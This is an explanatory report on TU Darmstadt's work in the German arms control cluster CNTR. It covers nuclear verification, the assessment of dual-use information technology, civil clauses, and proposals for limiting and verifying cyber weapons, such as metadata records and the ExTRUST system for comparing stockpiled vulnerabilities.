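# TU Darmstadt's part in the German arms control cluster CNTR: dual-use information technology, cyber arms control and AI

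## What is CNTR, and what does TU Darmstadt do in it?

The Cluster for Natural and Technical Science Arms Control Research (CNTR) is a German research project on new technologies and arms control. The Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (PRIF) leads it, with the Technical University of Darmstadt (TU Darmstadt) and the Justus Liebig University of Giessen as partners. The German Foreign Office funds the project, which began in January 2023. The cluster brings political scientists together with physicists, chemists, biologists, engineers and computer scientists. TU Darmstadt contributes mostly physics and computer science. The computer science comes from PEASEC (Science and Technology for Peace and Security), a research group led by Christian Reuter.

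Arms control consists of agreed limits on the possession, spread or use of weapons, together with measures that build confidence between states. In the textbook chapter *Arms Control and Its Applicability to Cyberspace*, Reinhold and Reuter (2024) distinguish caps on the number of weapons from disarmament "down to zero" and from bans on a particular type of weapon.

Verification means the methods by which each party to such limits finds out whether the others keep to the agreement. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, members have to declare their stocks and relevant plants, and international inspectors then visit and compare what they find with the declarations. Reuter, Altmann and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Zur naturwissenschaftlich-technischen Friedens- und Konfliktforschung* that the members of the Biological Weapons Convention have never agreed on a verification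 mechanism, so judgments about who complies rest on inadequate and often opaque methods. The same article describes a serious loss of trust among the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, who, despite its inspections, could no longer deal constructively with the use of chemical weapons in Syria.

A technology is dual-use if it can serve both civilian and military ends, or both beneficial and harmful ones. Nuclear power is the classic example. Reuter said in a TU Darmstadt interview, *Computer science for peace* (2020), that scientists in the 1950s and 1960s were already asking how to make sure it supplied energy but not material for bombs.

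### Why the cluster came about

Plans for something like CNTR predate the war in Ukraine. In 2019 the German Council of Science and Humanities, which advises the federal and state governments on research policy, published recommendations on peace and conflict research. It found that the scientific and technical side of the field had suffered a serious loss of competence in recent years and advised the governments to create more senior posts. A year later, Reuter and colleagues reported that Germany had full professorships on this side of the field at two universities, Darmstadt and Hamburg, and a junior professorship at RWTH Aachen. Most other posts were in peace research institutes, which usually leaned towards political science.

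Reuter and the physicist Malte Göttsche, who wrote that article with two others, now lead groups in CNTR, so they were arguing for their own field. But readers can check the number of professorships themselves, and it was the Council that concluded competence had been lost.

The shortage matters because many questions in arms control can only be answered by technical means. For example, secret plants that extract plutonium from spent reactor fuel give off krypton-85, a noble gas. Inspectors could find these plants by detecting the gas in the atmosphere, but somebody has to develop the measurement. Newer technologies make inspection harder. Reuter and colleagues noted that what 3D printers and DNA synthesis machines make depends only on the control data, and so on software. Production can then move into small, inconspicuous buildings, and inspectors can learn little about what a machine has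 made by looking at it.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 added urgency. PRIF's *Cluster for Natural and Technical Science Arms Control Research (CNTR)*, the project description, cites drones, precise air defence and cyber capabilities as examples of how far technology can shift the balance on a battlefield. It also points to Russian disinformation about alleged biological and chemical weapons activities in Ukraine. The war probably explains the cluster's timing better than its design. When PRIF presented the cluster to the press in September 2023, its deputy director Christopher Daase tied both the project and a new Darmstadt professorship to the Council's recommendations, according to PRIF's *Neue Technologien verstehen und Rüstungskontrolle stärken* (2023).

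The end date has since moved. PRIF's project page gives the term as January 2023 to December 2026, and PRIF (2024) still told the press that the funding would last four years. PRIF (2025) gave the dates as 2023 to 2027 when it announced that year's report. PRIF's *Technologien, die Erkenntnisse für die Sicherheitspolitik liefern* (2026), the press release of 3 November 2026, also gives these years. The Foreign Office most likely decided before November 2025 to extend the project into 2027. PRIF does not seem to have announced the extension separately or named the month in which the funding now ends.

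### The three research groups

CNTR started with two research groups and gained a third in 2024. Two of the three have a leader from Darmstadt.

| Group | Leaders | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging Disruptive Technologies | Christian Reuter (TU Darmstadt) and Niklas Schörnig (PRIF) | New military technologies, including cyber operations and AI |
| Chemical and Biological Weapons Control | Peter Schreiner (Giessen) and Una Jakob (PRIF) | The bans on both kinds of weapon |
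| Science for Nuclear Diplomacy | Malte Göttsche (TU Darmstadt and PRIF) | Verification and reduction of nuclear arsenals |

Göttsche and Daase are the speakers of the whole cluster, and a research area on arms control law complements the three groups.

"Emerging disruptive technologies" are new technologies that could upset existing balances of military power, for instance by letting a weaker state overtake a stronger one. PRIF counts hypersonic missiles, military robots, autonomous weapons, cyber operations, military AI and quantum computers among them. Reuter and Schörnig's group studies how dangerous such technologies become in military hands, how their control could be verified, and whether some of them could improve verification itself. Verification is hard because traditional arms control caps the number of weapons and counts them, and PRIF considers such caps difficult or virtually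 impossible to apply to any of these technologies. Software is hard to cap because copies cost nothing and take up no room.

### Nuclear verification in Darmstadt

In June 2024, Göttsche took up a professorship for peace research in the natural sciences. TU Darmstadt and PRIF set it up jointly within CNTR, in the university's physics department, and the Foreign Office provided the initial funding. His group works at both TU Darmstadt and PRIF. He came from RWTH Aachen, where he had been assistant professor of nuclear verification and disarmament.

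His best-known subject is nuclear archaeology, a way of testing whether a state has declared all the material it has made for weapons. Plutonium forms when uranium in a reactor absorbs neutrons, and the same neutrons gradually change the composition of the reactor's structure. Those changes remain after the fuel has gone. Researchers can measure them in samples and use computer models of the plant to estimate how much plutonium it could have produced in its lifetime. If that estimate is well above the amount the state declared, some of the material may be undeclared. The method only works if the state lets somebody into the reactor. The estimate also has a margin of error, and in a large programme even a small margin could hide enough material for several weapons.

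The group also has a project called nuSENTRY, which deals with reactors that are still running, in particular the small modular reactors that several countries plan to build and the reactors in submarines of states without nuclear weapons. A working reactor emits antineutrinos, particles that an operator cannot shield from a detector. TU Darmstadt describes a plan to combine antineutrino readings with measurements of neutrons and muons. Göttsche also works on radiation detectors that would confirm that an object due to be dismantled is a real warhead.

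None of this work is for a treaty now being negotiated. According to the announcement of his inaugural lecture, part of TU Darmstadt's *Research for nuclear arms control*, the war and the political climate rule out disarmament initiatives for the foreseeable future. The argument for doing the work anyway is that verification techniques can take many years to develop, and negotiators will need them immediately if disarmament becomes politically possible. Much the same reasoning applies to research on controlling cyber weapons, on which states have no binding agreement.

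The new chair also continues a local tradition. In the 1980s, Darmstadt scientists from physics, biology, economics and mathematics founded IANUS, a working group on science, technology and security. It received the Göttingen Peace Prize in 2000. IANUS still exists as part of a university forum, and TU Darmstadt has made Göttsche's professorship in physics and Reuter's in computer science responsible for its content.

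### PEASEC

Reuter's group dates from 2017 and belongs to the computer science department. Reuter is also affiliated with the department of history and social sciences. Arms control is only part of the group's work, which has three themes: human-computer interaction in safety-critical settings, information technology for peace and security, and resilient infrastructure.

In the 2020 interview, Reuter said that projects combining the two disciplines start from a problem in society, and the technical questions come later. The researchers first use the methods of empirical social science, for instance to find which narratives people use on social media to manipulate opinion during a conflict, and then build something in response. One result was "Trusty Tweet", a browser plug-in that flags signs of fake news. Reuter admitted that working this way is demanding, because each side has to understand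 the other's field and both disciplines have to accept the results.

In the same interview, Reuter describes a cyber weapon as usually a combination of a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker could use, and an exploit, which is code that uses it, although experts dispute the definition. A state that wants such weapons has a reason to keep quiet about the flaws it discovers, because the manufacturer would repair them if it knew, and the weapon would stop working. Meanwhile, everyone else who runs the same software stays exposed, including power companies. The best-known case of such a weapon in use is Stuxnet, a computer worm that disrupted Iran's uranium enrichment in 2010.

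Attribution means establishing who carried out an attack. Reuter told TU Darmstadt that a satellite can detect a rocket launch, but that nearly three years after hackers got into the German government's network in December 2017, nobody had fully traced the intrusion. His claim that such activities generally cannot be tracked is too strong, since governments do publicly blame one another for particular attacks. But they find it hard to prove the accusation to others without revealing how they know. Often it is unclear even whether an incident was crime, espionage or a deliberate provocation by another state.

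On dual use, he argued that developers should design software from the start to offer few openings for misuse, but acknowledged that software is easy to change afterwards and adapt to purposes its makers never intended. The next section describes how PEASEC tries to assess that risk.

Thea Riebe, a postdoctoral researcher at PEASEC, specialises in the dual use of information technology and in confidence-building measures, according to nonproliferation.eu's *Science and Technology for Peace and Security*. Stefka Schmid completed her doctorate in the group (PEASEC, 2025) and wrote with Reuter on the international competition over AI. PEASEC's *Legal Notice & Privacy Policy* no longer lists her on the team.

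Thomas Reinhold, a computer scientist, wrote or co-wrote most of the proposals on cyber weapons. He became a doctoral candidate at PEASEC in 2018 and a part-time researcher there in 2019, according to PRIF's *Dr Thomas Reinhold*, and he joined PRIF in 2023 to work in CNTR. That year he also finished his dissertation under Reuter, on de-escalation and arms control in cyberspace. PEASEC's *Dr. Thomas Reinhold (PostDoc)* lists him as a former associate, with the dates 2018 to 2024, so he belonged to both institutions for about a year. He still publishes with Reuter.

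Anja-Liisa Krichbaum is a doctoral researcher at PEASEC who works on autonomous weapons, human control over them and cyber arms control. Many of her publications are under the name Gonsior, and PEASEC lists her work under both names on a single profile.

Her list also shows that CNTR research is hard to separate from the group's other work. PEASEC labels each publication with the projects behind it. In 2026 Krichbaum, Helene Pleil and Reuter published a journal article on what cyber arms control could learn from chemical weapons control, and a chapter on the same subject for CNTR. Only the chapter has the CNTR label; the article is labelled with two other projects. Much of the group's earlier work on cyber weapons appeared before the cluster existed or in the year it began.

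### The CNTR Monitor

That chapter appeared in the *CNTR Monitor*, the cluster's yearly open-access report on technology and arms control. Göttsche and Daase edit it. Each issue covers current trends in military and civilian technology, examines one focus topic at length and makes recommendations, mainly to policymakers.

The first issue, in 2024, focused on dual use. It covered AI, drones and 3D printing in current wars, and examined the life sciences closely because the academic debate on dual use is most developed there. In CNTR Monitor's *Editorial* (2024), the editors thanked two outside specialists, Jürgen Altmann and Kathryn Nixdorff, for reviewing drafts. Altmann had written the 2020 article on the state of the field with Reuter and Göttsche, so the review came from within a small community of experts.

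The 2025 issue dealt with AI in global security. Reuter and Schmid wrote its chapter on the geopolitical race for AI, according to PEASEC's *CNTR Monitor 2025*. The 2026 issue, *Verification in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, came out in November 2026. Few treaties with formal verification regimes remain in force, so the issue explores ways to gather reliable knowledge about weapons both with and without treaties, according to CNTR's *Virtual Book Launch* (2026). The technologies it covers include satellite images, quantum sensors, AI for sifting data and methods for tracing genetically modified material to its origin.

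## How does PEASEC judge whether information technology is dual-use?

Controls on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons depend largely on things that inspectors can count, weigh or stop at a border. Software is hard to control this way because it is so easy to copy and alter, and most of it has many uses. Herbert Lin, an American specialist in cyber policy, argues that information technology (IT) should not count as dual-use in the way that physics, chemistry and biology do, because processing information is a general purpose and harms nobody directly. Riebe, Schmid and Reuter (2024) report this objection in their textbook chapter *Dual-Use Information Technology* but keep the term.

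In the dissertation *Technology Assessment of Dual-Use ICTs*, Riebe (2023) argued that one can judge a particular technology in a particular use, but not IT as a whole. Malicious software resembles biological weapons in that both are hard to trace to a culprit, attractive to weaker actors and unpredictable in the damage they do. Robotics raises other questions, since similar control software can steer a delivery vehicle or a weapon. Riebe defended the dissertation in November 2022, shortly before CNTR began.

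### One program, several answers

The term "dual-use" has several meanings. In export control, it usually refers to goods with both civilian and military applications. In *Creative Uses of IT*, the 2026 revision of the textbook chapter, Riebe, Schmid and Reuter link this meaning to nuclear technology, over which states had a monopoly.

The philosopher John Forge proposed a different test in 2010. He calls an item dual-use if there is a sufficiently high risk that somebody will use it to design or produce a weapon, or a sufficiently great threat that it will become part of an improvised weapon, even though its makers mainly intended something else. Life scientists, who worry about terrorists and laboratory accidents, look at consequences instead. The World Health Organization (WHO) applies the term to research that should bring a clear benefit but "could easily be misapplied to do harm". TU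 Darmstadt's civil clause combines several tests by requiring both peaceful goals and civilian purposes.

A program that scans Twitter for early reports of software flaws, for example, can help security teams react quickly. Armies need such warnings as much as companies do, so it has civilian and military applications. It probably does not meet Forge's test, since it is neither a weapon nor an obvious part of one. But somebody could use the same code to scan the accounts of political activists, so it may count as dual-use under the WHO's definition. Under the civil clause, the answer also depends on what the researchers want to achieve and for whom.

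The definitions also differ in whom they are meant to protect. Riebe connects the civil-military test and Forge's test with state security, and the WHO's with the security of individuals. She also warns that a very wide definition would cover harmless science and stop being useful, while a narrow one would miss real dangers. In 2026, Riebe and colleagues use a fairly wide definition, under which a technology is dual-use if it has civilian and military relevance, if misuse could cause significant harm, or if it could form part of a weapon. Much of computer science meets at least one of these conditions, so calling a technology dual-use is of little help until somebody identifies a specific misuse and asks how likely it is.

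### Export control of encryption and spyware

The Wassenaar Arrangement of 1995 is the main international agreement on exports of conventional arms and dual-use goods. Its roughly 40 member states keep common control lists, but the agreement is not legally binding, and each state controls exports under its own law.

Encryption was the first kind of IT that states controlled as dual-use. After the Second World War it mattered mostly to armed forces, and the United States restricted its export. Then the web created civilian demand, and in the 1990s the US government looked for ways to let encryption spread while keeping its access to messages. One way was to limit the length of keys, the secret numbers used to decrypt messages. Each additional bit doubles the number of possible keys, so an intelligence agency can feasibly try them all only if the key is short. Another was key escrow, in which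 somebody keeps a copy of the key for law enforcement. Programmers and civil rights activists fought these measures in what became known as the crypto wars.

The export rules also weakened protection for people who threatened nobody. For her dissertation, Riebe and three colleagues compared US export rules with US surveillance programmes from 1990 to 2021. When online communication spread around the world in the 2000s, many services lacked strong encryption. The National Security Agency benefited from this and from the data that companies handed over, though the comparison cannot show that officials kept the export rules to help the agency. The US government gradually exempted mass-market products and reduced the paperwork for exporters. Riebe concludes that export control has limited effect once a technology is in everyday use, and that governments then have to pay more attention to the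 companies that carry the messages.

Intrusion software, which gets past a computer's defences and extracts data, was added to the Wassenaar lists in 2013. The controls apply to systems for creating, delivering or operating it. Security companies, which also break into computers to test them, complained that the vague wording put their research at risk. The rules do exempt some common tools, such as debuggers and programs for taking software apart to see how it works.

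The EU introduced similar controls in 2014. Member states must refuse an export licence if there is a clear risk that the buyer will use the equipment for internal repression. Riebe and colleagues cite a civil rights organisation as saying that the Turkish government used the German spyware FinFisher in 2016 and 2017, although Germany had not approved its export. They treat the case as a loophole, but an export without a licence looks more like a failure of enforcement, which a better definition would not have prevented. Their main conclusion is that robust regulation is difficult because attack tools and security tools have so much in common. This explains well why the rules hinder defenders, but less well why they did not stop the export of FinFisher.

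### Does AI pass from civilian research into weapons?

AI was not on the Wassenaar lists when the group revised its chapter. Whether AI needs controls of its own depends partly on how easily know-how moves between civilian companies and arms makers. Schmid, Riebe and Reuter (2022) used patents to study this movement in *Dual-Use and Trustworthy?*. Patents cite earlier patents, so a weapons patent that cites an AI patent is a sign that knowledge has moved from AI into weapons development.

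The study covered 5,365 patents from EU member states, dated January 2008 to June 2018, in the official classes for AI and for weapons and ammunition. The analysis used only the 724 that cited other patents, which made 2,438 citations in total. The outline of Riebe's dissertation gives 804 patents for the same study. None of the citations connected the AI class with the weapons classes.

Since a company's patents may not reveal its business, the researchers then looked at the owners of the German patents. They counted a company as part of the defence industry if it was among the world's 100 largest arms sellers or if arms made up more than half of its sales. Again they found almost no exchange. Civilian companies cited a defence company's patent in three cases, while Rheinmetall, a German arms manufacturer, cited 231 of its own patents.

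This contradicts the common expectation that AI moves easily into military industry because it is intangible. But it is weak evidence that armies don't use civilian AI. Schmid and colleagues acknowledge that some patents are secret, and that companies may prefer trade secrets and can buy machine learning as a service. The US, China and Japan also file many more AI patents than the EU. Above all, an army that buys a civilian product leaves no patent citation. Six years after the data end, CNTR (2024) described armed forces using AI to manage the battlefield in Ukraine and to select targets in Gaza.

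Riebe also tried to follow people instead of patents, using 513 career histories from LinkedIn. Employees of German defence suppliers had changed jobs 3.24 times on average, compared with 4.61 for people who had worked mostly in civilian industry. Fewer moves probably mean that less know-how leaves the defence firms, but the averages include job changes within the same sector.

For the other half of the AI study, Schmid and colleagues read 13 documents from Fraunhofer IOSB, a German institute that does civilian and military research. Terms related to explainability appeared 76 times in the civilian documents and 7 times in the military ones, while terms for robustness appeared once in the civilian documents and 13 times in the military ones. They conclude that guidelines for trustworthy AI should take account of where people will use a system. Thirteen documents, some of them flyers and web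 pages, can suggest a difference between civilian and military research but not establish it, and a single project on self-driving cars accounts for much of the civilian interest in explainability.

### How early can anyone foresee a military use?

Patents record past developments, but five members of the cluster, none of them from PEASEC, discussed foresight in the focus chapter of the first Monitor. They argued that military uses are easier to identify in existing technologies and prototypes than in basic research, where they often appear as an unintended consequence. In one of their examples, from 2001, Australian researchers who wanted to make mice infertile accidentally destroyed the animals' immunity to mousepox, and others feared that somebody could use the same method with human smallpox.

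Even a correct forecast can go out of date. Computer processors that Western states restricted during the Cold War are now harmless for export purposes, while the US tries to keep the newest chip-making technology from China. Technology can also look the same whatever its purpose. Research on how the immune system responds to a pathogen can help to strengthen that response or to evade it, so an observer has to know what the researchers intend. The chapter offers no way of predicting military uses. It recommends that individual researchers consider possible consequences critically, and suggests that technologies with grave implications for security may need new institutions as well.

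Riebe and colleagues quote the British scholar David Collingridge on the same difficulty: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. They recommend assessing a technology repeatedly during development, and they draw on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that the pessimistic scenario should guide a decision when the outcome is uncertain.

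Taken literally, Jonas's rule would stop much harmless work, since almost any program has a pessimistic scenario. Britta Siegmund, who co-chairs the joint committee on security-relevant research of two major German science organisations, similarly told Dreyer (2026, *Militärforschung*) that anyone who has read enough crime novels can find a security problem anywhere. Her committee therefore considers only knowledge, products or technologies that a third party could use directly to do significant harm. She admits that this leaves little research to consider. Such a narrow definition saves effort but may exclude basic research, where Collingridge thought change was still easy.

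### Assessment during design

Legislators decide which technologies a society permits, managers decide which products to build, and developers make choices such as which AI model or database to use. Riebe and colleagues want developers to also use their knowledge to inform managers and legislators.

To address the developers' role, the group uses value-sensitive design, which treats values such as privacy as requirements for a technology. Riebe applied this method to dual use in three steps.

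| Step | What the researchers ask | Who answers | What can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Who will use the technology, whom will it affect, and how could it do harm? | Existing research, experts | Purpose, intended users, sources of data |
| Empirical | What do these people value, and where do their values conflict? | Future users, the public | Requirements |
| Technical | Does a working version meet the requirements? | Developers, through tests | Algorithms, amount of data, settings |

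The researchers should then repeat the cycle with what they have learned. To build a value into software, they first turn the value into a rule and then turn the rule into a specification. Privacy, for example, could become the rule that a program should collect no more data than it needs, and then a limit on the accounts it reads.

Riebe's main example is CySecAlert, a program that searches Twitter for news of cyber threats. She and her colleagues developed it for Germany's public computer emergency response teams, which help government bodies deal with attacks. For the conceptual step, they reviewed 73 publications on similar systems. Only 11 discussed ethical, legal or social effects, although the publications named law enforcement as a user 58 times. Surveillance was therefore an obvious possible misuse.

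The researchers then held nine interviews and a focus group of seven people. Accuracy, security and efficiency emerged as the most important values, and the researchers identified conflicts between accuracy, privacy and transparency. From another 15 interviews and 25 documents, they found that the response teams differ so much in resources and rules that any system would have to be adaptable. In a survey of 1,093 people in Germany, respondents accepted such monitoring more readily if they saw a greater need for it and less readily if they had stronger privacy concerns.

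CySecAlert collects tweets only from selected expert accounts. During training, a person labels the tweets whose classification is least certain, which reduces the number of labelled examples needed. In tests, the system detected up to 93.8 per cent of relevant events, with a false alert rate of 14.81 per cent, and could process new tweets within 15 minutes.

It is unclear whether the assessment changed the design. Riebe presents the small amount of data as a response to what the stakeholders wanted, but she also reports that relying on experts improves the program's performance, so engineers might have chosen the same design without asking anyone about privacy. The publication dates don't support her account either, because the paper on CySecAlert appeared in 2021, two years before those on value conflicts and the public survey, although the research may have overlapped. A comparison with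 a team that had skipped the assessment would be better evidence, but the dissertation doesn't include one.

The finished design also restricts only those who choose to keep it. A police force with the code could replace the list of security experts with a list of protesters. Riebe completed only one technical cycle, so she did not test whether repetition improves the result. In a review she cites, only four of 17 value-sensitive design projects left room for repetition.

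### The civil clause

TU Darmstadt assesses research earlier, when somebody proposes a project. In 1973 it first committed to taking research money only from non-military sources. Its senate adopted the present civil clause in 2012, and in 2014 the university added a procedure, which many other universities with such clauses lack.

Researchers answer eight questions about their own project. They say whether it is basic research, whether its intent is peaceful and whether it serves a civilian end. If a military use is possible, they have to say whether the project goes beyond protection, supply, intelligence or immediate defence. They also say whether the funder belongs to the military or sells to it, whether they could become dependent on that funder, and whether an agreement could delay or prevent publication. If the answers raise concern, the ethics commission votes on a recommendation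 to the university's leadership.

Under the clause, research should "exclusively pursue peaceful goals and serve civilian purposes". The questionnaire is more permissive and allows some defensive work. Riebe and colleagues say that civil clauses do not prevent all military-related research, and that the Darmstadt form is meant to help researchers think about their projects, not to shame them. They do not report how many projects the commission has examined, changed or stopped, so their published work on the clause, too, gives no evidence that assessment changes what people build.

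Ethics committees at many other German universities ask about misuse instead of military purpose. Their advice is not binding either. In its report on these committees, the German Research Foundation (DFG) leaves the decision whether to pursue a project to the individual researcher.

### The dispute over civil clauses

The civil clauses of about 76 German universities have come under pressure since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In 2024 the conservative CDU/CSU group questioned their usefulness in parliament (Deutscher Bundestag, *Pläne der Bundesregierung zur Forschungssicherheit im Lichte der Zeitenwende*, 2024). Bavaria prohibited such clauses in a law to support the armed forces. In March 2026 the state's constitutional court upheld the prohibition but ruled that Bavaria may not force universities to cooperate with the military, according to a report in a left-wing newspaper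 (Stemmler, *Zum Abschuss freigegeben*, 2026). The ruling does not apply to Darmstadt, which is in Hesse. In May 2026 a technical university in Bochum adopted a new clause (THGA, *Zivilklausel der Technischen Hochschule Georg Agricola*, 2026).

Critics say the clauses make it harder to equip the armed forces, which are democratically legitimate and need technology to defend the country. They also say the clauses threaten research funding and academic freedom. The national academy of engineering, acatech, argues that Germany's separation of civilian and military innovation wastes opportunities in fields such as AI and cybersecurity, and makes it more likely that sensitive civilian findings will reach military users without any coordination. The German Council of Science and Humanities observes in a position paper (Wissenschaftsrat, 2025) that more and more research is inherently dual-use,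 which makes it harder to separate civilian and military research.

Supporters of civil clauses fear that military money will decide which questions scientists ask and what they may publish. The EU plans to open its civilian research programme to dual-use projects, and the campaign Zivilklausel Uni Köln (2026) calls this militarisation by the back door, at the expense of civilian research. Riebe also writes about the Darmstadt clause as a supporter. In *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (2025), she and Altmann published a statement for FONAS, a German association of scientists who work on disarmament, against undermining the separation of civilian and military research.

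PEASEC's patent study partly supports acatech's diagnosis, because it found hardly any exchange between the two sectors in AI, but it cannot show whether more exchange would be good. The argument has continued at TU Darmstadt, but the rule has not changed. PEASEC announced a university forum on security-relevant research for February 2026. The ethics commission still checks projects against the clause and has meetings scheduled into 2027. How much the clause matters in practice depends on how strictly the commission reads it. If it stops very little, as its defenders' reassurances suggest, it barely hinders rearmament and does little to keep research civilian.

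## Can cyber weapons be limited, and could anyone check?

A civil clause binds only the university that adopts it. Armed forces and intelligence services can get cyber weapons elsewhere, so limiting what they hold or do would take an agreement between states. Reinhold (2023), in *Towards a Peaceful Development of Cyberspace*, cites a 2013 United Nations survey that counted at least 47 states with military cyber programmes, ten of them with offensive aims. The book is his dissertation, and CNTR builds on this work, but other programmes funded it.

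### Why the usual kind of treaty does not fit

*Challenges for Cyber Arms Control* (Reinhold, Pleil and Reuter, 2023) uses a literature review and expert interviews to examine why states have no treaty on cyber weapons. Helene Pleil works at ESMT Berlin, a business school. Reinhold and colleagues also used the interviews to compare cyber weapons with chemical weapons. They report 14 interviews for that comparison, so the first study probably draws on the same 14. A sample this small can reveal obstacles to a treaty, but cannot show how many diplomats or officers would agree.

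One obstacle is defining a cyber weapon, since a treaty has to specify what it limits. Most definitions depend on what the attacker intended or what damage followed, and nobody can be sure of either before the attack. Reinhold and Reuter tried to solve this in 2021 with a model that scores measurable features of a program, from its development to its deployment. They used it to classify three cases without guessing anyone's intent. Reinhold offers the model as an aid for judging individual cases and does not claim it draws sharp boundaries.

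Dual use makes a ban difficult even with a good definition. States can't ban computers or USB sticks the way they can ban nuclear weapons. Attack software also has legitimate uses, so finding it during an inspection wouldn't prove a violation.

Inspectors also cannot count programs as they count missiles, and owners can hide software in encrypted storage that looks like empty space. Because software is easy to copy, proliferation, the spread of weapons to new owners, is hard to stop. North Korea could not compete with larger powers in conventional weapons, but it has become a powerful actor in cyberspace. Criminals and activists also have cyber tools, and treaties between states do not usually bind them.

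Private companies own much of the infrastructure and make most of the products, so governments would need their cooperation. The tools also change faster than diplomats negotiate, so a list of banned software could be out of date before a treaty came into force. If a member broke the treaty, the others would have to identify the violator, and attribution is slow and disputed.

The experts also saw little political will. States are still finding out what cyber operations can do for them, and they fear giving up an advantage that their rivals would keep. This reluctance may matter more than any of the technical obstacles, since states agreed to ban chemical weapons even though many chemicals are also dual-use.

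### Banning attacks instead of weapons

Pleil concluded from the study that no regulation of the technology will work and that states should ban certain actions instead, according to ESMT Berlin's *Sanction the use of cyberweapons, not the weapons themselves* (2024). Pleil (2024) made the same case in a Euronews article. The Stimson Center's *Reimagining Cyber Arms Control*, which examines two arms export agreements, also favours rules on behaviour and outcomes over rules on technology.

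A ban on attacking certain targets, such as hospitals, would not need a definition of a cyber weapon, and it would still apply when the software changed. In 2015 states took a step in this direction when a United Nations expert group agreed on voluntary norms, including one against damaging another country's critical infrastructure.

A ban on using cyber weapons deters little if nobody can find out who broke it. Reinhold and Sven Herpig, a specialist in cyber security policy, described in 2018 how attribution works. Investigators start with technical traces, such as network connections, which may lead to a computer whose owner knows nothing of the attack. Intelligence services can add what they have learned from informants or intercepted messages. Finally, analysts ask who benefits and whether somebody wanted to blame another state.

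Governments also have to keep much of the best evidence secret, because revealing it would help the attacker avoid detection next time. A ban on use therefore postpones verification until after an attack, when tensions are high and time is short. It would still give governments an agreed standard to cite when they accuse one another.

Preparations for an attack are harder to cover. States enter foreign networks in peacetime to spy, and the same access can later serve for sabotage. Until damage occurs, the victim can hardly tell which the intruder intended. Reinhold and Reuter studied Russia's war against Ukraine and found no cyberwar that replaced conventional force, but they thought the war could lead to more intrusions in peacetime. They also noted the large role of volunteers and other non-state groups on both sides, some allegedly acting on a state's orders. A government can encourage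 such groups and then deny responsibility for them.

### What inspectors could measure

Pleil said that the experts saw no chance for verification because it would be too intrusive. Reinhold, her co-author, is more hopeful. In *Verification in Cyberspace* (2024), Reinhold and Reuter look for measurements that inspectors could take from outside a computer system without altering it.

Arms control treaties restrict where states keep weapons, how many they own, or to whom they sell them, or they set a threshold for some measurable property. Reinhold and Reuter consider thresholds the most promising for cyberspace, because what matters there is how much a state uses its technology and for what purpose. They propose two sets of measurements.

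The first concerns the size of a facility. Inspectors would record its power supply and consumption, its cooling, the capacity of its network connections, how many links it has to other networks and how many staff it needs. These are hard to disguise, and a sudden increase could indicate a new military cyber unit. The security company Mandiant used similar evidence in 2013, when it linked attacks on US companies to a Chinese military unit partly through the growth of the local network infrastructure.

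The second set concerns use. Every transmission carries metadata, including the addresses of the sender and recipient, the time and the amount of data. Inspectors could record this metadata, notice when somebody uses a service that hides the origin of a connection, and search the traffic for exploits of known flaws.

The records are useless if their owner can edit them. Reinhold and Reuter therefore suggest that each new entry contain a digital fingerprint calculated from the entries before it. Changing an old entry would then invalidate every later one. This protects existing entries, but it cannot reveal that a connection was never recorded.

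Measurements of size would show that a facility had grown, but not why. They could also miss a small team. Brown and Friedman, who compared cyber weapons with chemical and biological weapons for an Israeli security institute, wrote that an advanced cyber warfare base might look no different from a college dormitory. Thresholds also go out of date. Reinhold and Reuter point out that a 10-kilowatt limit on a facility's power supply would allow far more computing several years later than when states agreed on it.

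Measurements of use show more, but monitors cannot directly detect an exploit for a flaw that only the attacker knows about. Reinhold and Reuter reply that most attackers use known flaws, and that inspectors could search stored records again later. They cite a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in which secret flaws had an average life of 6.9 years, so inspectors might have to keep records for years. Metadata alone would rarely reveal which flaw an attacker had used, so inspectors would also need the content of the traffic, which a military would be least willing to hand over.

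Most of the equipment already exists, since data centres monitor power, cooling and traffic for their own purposes. Using it to verify a treaty is only a proposal. Reinhold and Reuter leave open how effective the measurements would be and how to stop states from evading them.

### How a state could show that it took no part

The same kind of record could help a wrongly accused state. An attacker may plant traces that point to somebody else, and in a tense situation the victim may retaliate before anyone has finished investigating. In 2023, Reinhold and Reuter outlined a system that would let the accused state offer evidence quickly.

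Before any accusation, the state would have to equip the networks of its armed forces and intelligence services to record both endpoints of every connection. It would also have to anonymise the records enough to protect its secrets and store them where nobody could alter them. If it were then accused of an attack, it would open the records for the period in question, and the accuser could search them for connections to the attacked systems.

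Reinhold sets four requirements for such a system. The records must go back far enough to satisfy the accuser. They must cover all relevant networks without disrupting them, and they must contain details of the endpoints, taken from information that is always available during transmission. Finally, even a hostile state must be able to trust how the system collects and stores the data. The system would not cover civilian networks, because monitoring them would amount to mass surveillance.

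Complete records would show that the monitored networks had no direct connection to the target, but that would be far from proof of innocence. A guilty state could use a network that it had never declared. Reinhold acknowledges that it could also attack through intermediaries or filter the data before they reached the storage, but argues that states have an interest in honesty, because the system only helps a state that others find credible.

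This makes the system most useful between states that distrust each other but do not expect outright fraud. An accuser who believes the other side keeps a second, hidden network will learn little from the records of the first. Reinhold and Reuter have not built the system, but they designed it around existing network equipment, so only the unalterable storage would be new.

### Comparing secret stockpiles

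The third proposal concerns security flaws that states keep secret to use in attacks. In 2017 the malicious program WannaCry spread around the world by exploiting a flaw stolen from a government's stockpile. A year later, Matthias Schulze and Reinhold used the case to analyse why states don't report such flaws to manufacturers.

Schulze and Reinhold described the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. If two states both report the flaws they find, everyone's computers become safer. If only one does, the other keeps its means of attack and gains an advantage. Since neither can see what the other is doing, both keep the flaws they find secret and remain exposed. Schulze and Reinhold suggested several ways out, such as legal limits on how long a state may keep a flaw secret, or an international programme to buy flaws before criminals do.

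ExTRUST, which Reinhold and four colleagues at TU Darmstadt published in 2023, focuses on software flaws that two states both know about. Such a flaw is less useful to each state because the other could use it too. Both might be willing to have it repaired, but neither can ask whether the other knows about it without revealing its own knowledge.

The system avoids this problem by using multi-party computation, a cryptographic method that lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing one another their data. Each state first describes every flaw in its stockpile with a standard, machine-readable identifier. The states' computers then jointly check for identical identifiers. If two states have entered the same flaw, only those two learn of the match. They can then report the flaw to the manufacturer, who repairs it.

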